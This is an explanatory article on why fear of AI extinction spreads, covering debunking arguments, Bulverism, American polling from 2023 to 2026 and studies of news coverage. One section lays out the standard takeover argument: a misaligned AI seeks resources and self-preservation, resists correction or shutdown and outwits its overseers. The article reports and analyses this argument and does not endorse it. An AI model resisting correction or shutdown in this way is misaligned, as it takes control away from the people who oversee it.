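# Why AI doomism spreads: media, fiction, psychology, incentives and the charge of hidden theology

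## What AI doomism is, and what explaining a belief can show

AI doomism is the view that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to destroy humanity or end humanity's control of its own future, or at least has a substantial chance of doing so. Most people who use the term reject the view. Those who hold it include some of the engineers and scientists who build AI systems, and in September 2026 their warnings became a subject of general public debate. Many critics respond by explaining why the warnings spread. They point to sensational news, films about murderous machines, anxious temperaments, moral certainty within like-minded groups, the money that companies make from seeming powerful, or an old religious story about the end of the world retold in technical language.

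The September argument began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training AI models there and earlier at OpenAI, another leading developer, and his public post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believe, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and become safe, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

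The first replies came within days. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read the warnings as a kind of advertising, because people who call their product a danger to the species are also saying that it is hugely important and worth enormous investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. From the political right, Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. In October the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

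These writers have little in common politically, but they all explain the warnings, at least in part, by something other than the danger. Philosophers who study knowledge have worked out fairly exactly what such an explanation, if correct, would show about the danger.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to use the term only for extinction, because the public debate about AI is mostly about extinction. They also complain that writers on both sides switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things.

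Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend for it, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the term "alignment" leaves open whether AI should follow people's stated wishes, their interests or their values, and whose wishes count when people disagree.

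A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. The figure means little without a date and a definition of the outcome. Hubinger's statement has both, since it concerns the death of all humans within the next ten years. Christiano warns of loss of control and adds that "most people could die", but gives no number. If a third person said "10%" and meant that humanity would lose control of its future at some point in the next few centuries, the figure would be similar to Hubinger's but the forecast would be very different.

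### One label, several beliefs

People apply the word "doomer" to at least three beliefs about AI, and an explanation that suits one may not suit the others.

Some people think doom is nearly certain if AI development continues. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others think the chance is substantial but well below 50%. They include Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI. Ball recounts that Hinton told the BBC Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Still others think doom is unlikely but worth trying to prevent. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can favour costly precautions without inconsistency, much as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen.

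AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, written by specialists and volunteers who want to reduce the risk, uses slightly different categories. It adds the fatalist, who thinks extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting, and says such people are common in discussions of climate but rare in discussions of AI. It also describes researcher Rob Bensinger's attempt to replace the single label with bands of p(doom). His names for the bands refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. People below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2 to 20% are "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80% are "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% are "AGI-grim". Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" could fall in the wary band or either band above it. The names have not caught on. Bensinger also separates the question of how likely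 doom is from the question of whether and when to build AGI, which the label "doomer" combines.

Critics use the label most. The linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors use it for what they describe as a subculture of people who fervently believe they are building a machine god (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, 2026). People who work on AI safety mostly avoid it, and one interviewee told TechTarget they had never heard anyone in the field call themselves a doomer. Some journalists use it without hostility. One article, which its author introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, opens by remarking that it is a weird time to be an AI doomer and consists of respectful interviews with Hinton and other worried experts.

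*Some reasons to not say doomer* argues that the label turns a belief, which a person could revise when the evidence changes, into an identity to defend. The same happens to people who define themselves as the opposite of doomers. Sceptics are also given labels. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, calls them "deniers", which suggests that they refuse to look at facts.

### The argument whose popularity needs explaining

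All three beliefs rest on roughly the same argument. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. In its simplest form, the argument has five premises.

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a system may end up with goals that its makers did not intend. Russell's comparison is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.
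2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will probably adopt certain intermediate goals that serve almost any purpose: staying in operation, gathering resources, becoming more capable, and keeping its goal unchanged.
3. AI may overtake human intelligence quickly, because a system that can improve itself can use each improvement to make the next.
4. When people notice that a system is not doing what they wanted and try to correct it or switch it off, the system will resist, because correction threatens its intermediate goals.
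5. A superintelligent system would foresee and defeat their efforts, so that people could not regain control.

The conclusion is that such a system could permanently end human control, and perhaps human life. A separate argument about misuse, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, doesn't depend on superintelligence or misaligned goals.

The five premises also show how people who accept the same reasoning can hold such different p(doom)s. If someone gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 60% for each premise the result is about 8%, and at 40% it is about 1%. Moderate disagreements about each premise are enough to move a person from "alarmed" to "fractionalist". These figures are only illustrative, but they mean that a critic who wants to explain Hubinger's belief has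 to explain a set of judgements about machines as well as a mood.

Critics also attack the premises. In Jacobin, for example, Seymour contends that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. If that is correct, the first two premises fail and the argument is unsound. Seymour also claims that the warnings work as a sales pitch. This second claim concerns what causes people to make or accept the warnings, and a reader can accept either claim without the other.

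The cause of a belief and the ground for it are easy to confuse because people use the word "because" for both. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy. The believer remembers that the child's name is Owen, and this memory is both a cause of the belief and a ground for it. In other cases the cause is not a ground, and "you believe that because..." can introduce something that has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

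### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument says that a belief lacks support because of what caused it. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) gives a simple example. You read a book about events on a distant planet and believe it. Then you learn that the author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet. You should stop believing what you read, even though nobody has shown you that it is false.

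Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the structure in two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: a person's belief is explained by some process X.
- Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

An argument of this kind about AI might run as follows. People believe that AI may destroy humanity because they grew up with films about machine revolts. Studios would have made those films whether or not real AI was dangerous. So the belief is unjustified. In this argument, the films are a truth-insensitive cause, meaning that they would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but their sincerity doesn't answer the argument, because a sincere belief can still have such a cause. Kahane's example is a doting mother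 who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

The causal premise is hard to establish because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane observes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no evidence against the theory. Such a cause debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for processes that do track the truth. A film that merely brings a question to someone's attention does not meet that standard. The chemist August Kekulé reportedly got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream of a snake eating its tail, and then tested the idea by experiment. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, uses the story to show that a bad origin matters little once a person has good evidence from elsewhere. A researcher who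 was frightened by *The Terminator* at age ten and later worked through the five premises may be in the same position. However, Kahane adds that reasons found afterwards do not rescue a belief if the same bias led the person to them.

AI raises a further difficulty because the belief is about the future, and a catastrophe that has not happened cannot cause anyone to expect it. If a belief were justified only when the fact believed helped to cause it, nobody could justifiably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. Korman discusses a revised condition, under which a belief about the future can be justified if some further fact explains both the belief and the event. The laws of nature, for example, explain both tomorrow's sunrise and our confidence in it. For AI, the further fact would be something about present systems and how people build them. A debunker therefore has to show that fear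 of AI does not depend on such facts, not just that the catastrophe has not happened.

Successfully debunking a belief usually removes a reason to hold it without showing that it is false. McBrayer gives the example of a driver who thinks the tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend discovers that the wire between tank and gauge has been cut, the driver no longer has a reason to think the tank is full, but has no reason to think it is empty either. If instead the factory had fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge read "full" whenever the tank was empty, the reading would be evidence of an empty tank. Kahane treats debunking as only removing support for a belief, but McBrayer argues from the wrongly fitted gauge that a belief's origin can sometimes count directly against its truth. Most explanations of AI doomism, if correct, would only remove a reason to believe it, as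 the cut wire does. To argue from them that AI is safe, a critic would need to show that warnings of this kind come from a source that is usually wrong. Critics who compare the warnings with failed prophecies are trying to show this.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Two familiar mistakes resemble a debunking argument. The first is the genetic fallacy, which treats a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true. The philosopher Maarten Boudry credits the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. His essay *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of Nazi Germany, the first country to pass a public smoking ban. That is no argument against smoking bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. As the title suggests, origins are sometimes relevant, and McBrayer agrees. If you draw a marble from an urn in which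 90% of the marbles are white, you know before looking that it is probably white. If you then see that it is black, what you see outweighs what you knew about the urn.

The second mistake is called Bulverism, after Ezekiel Bulver, a character the writer C. S. Lewis invented in the 1940s as its discoverer. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how the opponent came to be so silly. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis compares the right procedure to checking a sum. Speculating about what answer the other person wanted will not find an error. One has to do the arithmetic, and only if it fails is there an error whose psychology needs explaining. Bulverism also flatters whoever practises it. In another line of the essay, quoted by a reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis describes it as the attempt to show "that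 the other man has causes and not reasons" while we have reasons and not causes.

Suppose AI companies do gain from talk of extinction. Someone who concludes from this that extinction will not happen commits the genetic fallacy. Someone who assumes that extinction will not happen, and uses the companies' gain to explain why others think it will, is a Bulverist. A debunker concludes only that people who believe in the danger because the companies announce it should stop relying on the announcement, and must show that the companies would have announced the danger even if it were not real. People easily confuse these arguments in public debate. Ball, for instance, writes that the real counter-argument to the warnings concerns "the framing" and not the numbers or probabilities. This may be fair as a comment on the press coverage, but it would be Bulverism as an answer to the five premises. Dismissing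 sceptics as "deniers" without first answering their objections would also be Bulverism.

People often conclude that a belief is false because someone has explained what causes it, and they do this well outside the dispute over AI doomism. The psychology paper *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* cites a 1998 newspaper headline that presented a woman's belief in God as just a chemical reaction in her brain. True beliefs also involve chemical reactions, so this explanation doesn't show whether her belief is true.

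### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much evidence a belief's popularity can provide, and how much of that evidence a debunker can take away. The risk counts as "serious" here if AI on its present course would lead to an existential catastrophe. Suppose a woman who has considered the arguments but knows nothing about other people's opinions puts the chance that the risk is serious at 10%. She then learns that fear of AI is widespread. She thinks such fear had an 80% chance of arising if the risk is serious, since danger tends to leave signs that people notice, and a 60% chance if it is not, since films and headlines would frighten many people anyway.

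Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.13

She should move from 10% to about 13%. What counts is the gap between the two probabilities of widespread fear, as other values show.

| Chance of widespread fear if the risk is serious | Chance of widespread fear if it is not | New estimate, starting from 10% |
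|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 7% |

The first two rows describe a partial debunking. Someone who thought that people rarely panic without cause, and then learns how readily headlines alarm them, raises the second probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and should lower their estimate of the danger from 23% to 13%. In the third row the debunking is complete. Fear is equally likely whether or not there is danger, so the belief's popularity is no evidence, and the estimate stays at 10%. It does not fall to zero, because the 10% rested on other grounds, which the debunker has not addressed. The belief's popularity counts against it only in the last row, where fear is *more* likely when there is no danger. That row corresponds to the wrongly fitted gauge.

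Few people who warn about AI cite the popularity of their view as a reason for it. McBrayer makes a parallel point about religion in reply to the scholar Joseph Bulbulia, who used the same Bayesian reasoning to argue that widespread belief in gods is weak evidence that gods exist. McBrayer says that hardly any believers had offered it as evidence.

Many people, however, rely on the testimony of insiders. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan quotes the remark, which encourages readers to trust those best placed to know. Ball objects that the press did trust them and hardly asked where their claims came from. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes how often we reject what people tell us by attributing a bias to them, and asks when that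 is reasonable. If commercial interest or group loyalty would have led Anthropic's staff to the same opinion in any case, a listener who has only their word for it loses a good deal of the reason to believe it, and much more than a listener who has examined the five premises.

### What to ask of each explanation

Anyone who wants to explain AI doomism away must therefore establish three things. The first is that the proposed cause is present, for example that news coverage is sensational or that those who issue warnings profit from them. This is a factual question, and critics sometimes offer only an anecdote as evidence.

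The second is that the proposed cause changes what people believe. Frightening films and frightened people can both exist without the films having caused the fear. A belief also usually has several possible causes. McBrayer lists four possible sources for one person's belief that God loves them, from parental teaching to religious experience, and notes that no conclusion follows until we know which of them produced the belief. A worried person may likewise have seen the films, read the headlines, talked to alarmed friends and studied the technical arguments. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one influence and hold the rest constant, or at least from surveys that follow the same people over time.

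The third is that the cause is truth-insensitive, and whether it is depends largely on how broadly one describes it. McBrayer's example is the human tendency to detect other minds nearby, which is reliable if one counts all the times it detects real people and unreliable if one counts only ghosts and goblins. Similarly, trusting the news leads to many true beliefs as a general habit, but it may be a poor way to learn about distant and dramatic dangers. News coverage might also partly track the truth, if journalists write more about AI when AI systems do more alarming things.

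Optimism about AI also has causes, and the same questions apply to it. Kahane stresses that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking. Investors in AI companies have money at stake in the belief that the technology is safe, some people are cheerful by temperament, and some films show friendly robots. Marks names commercial pressure among the reasons companies keep building systems that their own staff fear. In Bender and colleagues' view, doomers and boosters both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. If hype produced that shared belief, debunking it weakens the case for expecting abundance as much as the case for fearing extinction.

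## How many people hold the belief and when it grew

An explanation of why AI doomism spreads has to fit the facts about when it spread and among whom. Nearly all of these facts come from opinion polls, and most polls about AI measure opinion only once. Our World in Data says comparable figures over long periods are rare, and lists two recurring surveys by YouGov, a British polling firm, among the few exceptions. Those surveys cover job losses and machine intelligence, but YouGov has also asked Americans the same question about extinction at intervals since April 2023.

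### Three years of one question

In a YouGov (2023) survey of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Shortly before the survey, more than a thousand technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. The figure was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and by late 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose between March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found it almost back to its April 2023 level in the spring of 2026.

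| Date of poll | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

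A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The ten-point fall after April 2023 and the recovery from late 2024 to April 2026 are both too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 43% and 45% could easily be sampling error. The share who were *very* concerned stayed between 16% and 19% in all five polls for which the table includes it.

The recovery was complete by April 2026, five months before Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the public argument about extinction, so the September warnings cannot have caused it. It coincided with a broader rise in negative views of AI. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Some of those who became concerned about extinction may have come to dislike AI in general and answered any poll question about it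 negatively.

The total stayed steady, but who is concerned changed a lot. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%. Each age group contains only a few hundred people, so the exact numbers are rough, but concern fell among the young and rose among the old, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

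### The political split

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put the figures at 61% and 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, the 19-point rise among them would alone add about 5 points to the national total.

Much of this gap probably opened during 2026. In the poll that ended on 2 April, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within sampling error, while independents were at 38%. These numbers are not exactly comparable with the other two pairs, because party and ideology are different measures and many Democrats do not call themselves liberal. However, a separate survey supports this timing. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center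 interviewed a panel of about 1,300 adults in February–March and again in June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years fell from 45% to 41% among Democrats and from 38% to 36% among Republicans. In a poll of 18–21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

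Party cues may be one cause. People with no settled opinion on a technical question often adopt the view of politicians they trust, or the opposite of the view held by politicians they distrust. For some time there were few such cues about AI. Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania professor quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of partisan polarisation on AI "particularly striking" and thought the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. By September 2026 President Trump was dismissing warnings about extinction and opposing a slowdown. This gave conservatives who trust him a reason to discount the warnings and liberals who distrust him a reason to believe them. If Trump would have taken that position whether or not AI was dangerous, his influence is a truth-insensitive cause of belief in both groups.

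The split does not show which group the cue moved. Perhaps nothing happened between 2023 and 2026 that should have made anyone more afraid, and liberals became more afraid out of hostility to Trump and the technology executives around him. Or perhaps the evidence of danger grew, liberals responded to it, and Trump's dismissals kept conservatives from doing so. Both accounts fit the figures of 61% and 44%. The split could also have arisen without a cue, because people who favour regulation anyway may find it easier to accept a danger that calls for it. In the Annenberg centre's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A researcher could test these accounts by showing the same warning to similar people and varying only which politician endorses it.

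Concern that AI could destroy humanity is common among both Trump and Harris voters. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The total was 60% among people who voted for Trump in 2024 and 70% among those who voted for Kamala Harris. The "almost certain" group was evenly split between Trump and Harris voters, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Slightly more Trump voters wanted to pause AI development (44%) than to continue it (40%), although Trump opposes slowing down.

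Public First also asked whether AI leaders' warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, as Seymour argues in Jacobin. About a quarter of respondents (26%) thought so, while about half thought the leaders believed their warnings.

### How the wording changes the answer

Between August 2025 and September 2026, polls of Americans put belief in an AI catastrophe at anything from 16% to 73%.

| Date | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
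|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Which are the likeliest causes of human extinction? (Choose up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
| May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| March–April 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat |
| October 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
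| September 2026 | Are you concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival? | 73% concerned |

These polls differ in more than wording. The two September polls followed a burst of public warnings, and the 27% comes from registered voters rather than all adults. Still, the highest figure, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is for concern about a *potential* threat, which people can feel even if they think the threat probably won't materialise. The two polls that used the word "likely" had very different results. In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share of voters who later thought extinction likely. Some respondents may take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilisation, while others may take it to mean the death of every person.

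In April 2023, YouGov ran a second poll to test its extinction question, after critics complained that the first had led people towards fear. In the first poll, the question came after one about machines overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the open letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one quoting the letter later, and asked about concern only after letting people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so the order of the questions had not produced the first result.

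The test did reveal a different effect. Early in the poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race must also worry about its ending, so the general figure should be at least as high as any specific one. YouGov compares the result to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine, and every poll about AI and extinction names one.

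People's concern about a threat also doesn't always match how likely they think it is. In the same poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI the figures were close, with 44% thinking it likely and 46% concerned. AI ranked fifth of nine threats by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. By likelihood, it ranked above only a worldwide inability to have children and an alien invasion.

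The time frame in a question affects the answers even more. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within 10 years and 51% within 1,000. Most questions about AI set no date. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to fix this in a poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, which partly replicated YouGov's. It asked about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50, and asked about worry separately. Of all these formats, a question with a date is the closest to asking people for their p(doom).

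Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). Only 2% picked an alien invasion, although a quarter of Americans had been at least somewhat concerned about one in April 2023. When people rate threats one at a time, they can call all of them worrying, as one in ten Americans did with the nine threats on the 2023 list. Some of the concern about AI therefore probably reflects a general readiness to say yes to frightening questions. But the share who picked AI was still about a third of the share who had been concerned about it, compared with less than a tenth for aliens.

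Limiting respondents to three choices also affected the party split. More Republicans (18%) than Democrats (12%) picked AI, apparently the reverse of the later split. However, 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left them only two for other issues.

Some changes of wording make little difference. In February and March 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 people about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% were concerned, close to the 45% for AI a month later. In April 2023 YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the open letter, and 60% when it cited both the letter and its critics.

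Answers to two questions from September 2026 are hard to interpret. Someone who is "almost certain" that AI *could* destroy humanity might expect it to happen, or might only be sure that it is possible. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 90% could both reasonably answer "realistic".

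### Agreeing with a pollster and acting on a belief

Few people who tell pollsters that AI may end humanity treat it as an urgent political issue. Lakshya Jain surveyed 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to name AI as a top issue.

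A voter can reasonably hold both views if they think extinction is likely but centuries away, or believe that no politician can prevent it. But if someone expects everyone to die and it changes none of their priorities, they may have formed that opinion only when the pollster called. Jain's poll also preceded the September warnings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call one important without ranking it above the others.

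In the YouGov poll of spring 2026, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 23% chose "scared" from a list of words for their feelings about advances in AI, while 54% chose "cautious". More respondents were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio (63%) and the replacement of jobs (45%) than about the end of the human race (18%). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, similarly concluded from the university's September poll that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Landymore's headline calls most Americans terrified, but it is based on a question about the size of a risk, not about fear.

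Where people have acted against AI, fear of extinction is seldom the obvious motive. In the Annenberg centre's panel, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the winter and summer of 2026, with increases among both Republicans (39% to 54%) and Democrats (57% to 69%). Respondents' expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same months. A data centre nearby can raise electricity bills, so a resident may oppose it without any view about superintelligence. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings in September, but YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that about half of Britons still used AI every week. A person can fear AI and still use a chatbot, since one person's abstaining would not make the world safer, but such wide use suggests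 that for many people the fear is not strong enough to change their habits.

### What the timing rules out

In April 2023, nearly half of Americans were already concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern dipped by about ten points in 2024 and had recovered by the spring of 2026. By September, liberals were much more concerned than they had been in 2023, while conservatives were not. Constant causes, such as old films about machines or a long-standing religious story about the end of the world, may explain why so many people were ready to be afraid, but they cannot explain these shifts unless something else changed how seriously people took them. News coverage, the abilities of AI systems and politicians' statements all changed during those years.

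## News coverage, sensationalism and the charge of distraction

News coverage of AI changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, so it could help explain why concern about extinction rose and fell in those years. But critics who blame the press make several different complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

Sensationalism makes something sound more frightening or exciting than the facts support. But a newspaper can also influence its readers without exaggerating. Agenda-setting is the choice of what to report, and framing is the choice of how to present it, through words, pictures and the people quoted, as Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen explain in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026). An editor who ran ten accurate stories about extinction and none about biased hiring software would be setting an agenda. A reporter could frame the release of a new AI model as a step towards superintelligence or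 as a product launch. Readers rarely accept a frame completely, because their education, values and experience of the subject affect how they interpret it.

### How an availability cascade works

A more ambitious complaint is that fear of AI feeds on itself. The standard account of such a process comes from an economist and a legal scholar, Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. They start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge how likely an event is from how easily they can bring it to mind. An availability cascade combines this shortcut with social influence:

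1. A striking event draws attention to a possible danger, and some people express alarm.
2. Other people, who know little about the danger themselves, infer from the alarm that it is probably real. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade.
3. Still others repeat the alarm, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want approval. This is a reputational cascade, and it can spread a statement that many of the speakers do not privately believe.
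4. All the talk makes the danger easier to bring to mind. It therefore seems more likely, which produces more talk.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such a process, whether for selfish or altruistic reasons. They also say that joining an informational cascade is not irrational, since people who lack information often do well to follow those who seem to have it.

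A cascade can spread a true belief as well as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights, and they think such campaigns often help by forcing a society to discuss a problem it has neglected. But in a cascade, the number of people who hold a belief is no longer a guide to the evidence for it. If a thousand people are alarmed because they heard one person's warning, their alarm provides no more evidence than that warning did.

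### How much of the news is about doom

If the press had created the fear of extinction by sheer volume, much of its AI coverage should be about extinction. Researchers have tested this by sorting articles by the risks they mention.

The widest of these studies, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and downloaded the text of 42,853 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified and summarised the negative effects of AI that each article reported, finding some in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. It also sorted the effects into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

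| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses and political manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive images) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team downloaded. Existential risk's share was higher in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%), and higher in Europe and the Middle East than elsewhere. These percentages are approximate because they rely on GPT-4o's labels. When Allaham and colleagues compared those labels with their own on 1,060 examples, the model scored 0.60 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, although they kept only the categories in which it found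 at least 70% of the relevant cases. But even if the true share for existential risk were twice as high, it would be about level with the share for cognitive risks and less than half the share for legal ones.

The same three researchers used a more accurate classifier for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The study is less useful on extinction, because the classification they borrowed puts it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with more ordinary faults. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Within it, left-wing American outlets tended to report that AI systems were unreliable, for example that a chatbot's safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated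 on loss of control and extinction.

This is a little surprising, because in later polls liberals became more worried than conservatives. If readers simply absorbed the emphasis of their own side's press, conservatives should have become more worried than liberals. But the articles predate this gap, and the outlets may have changed their emphasis since.

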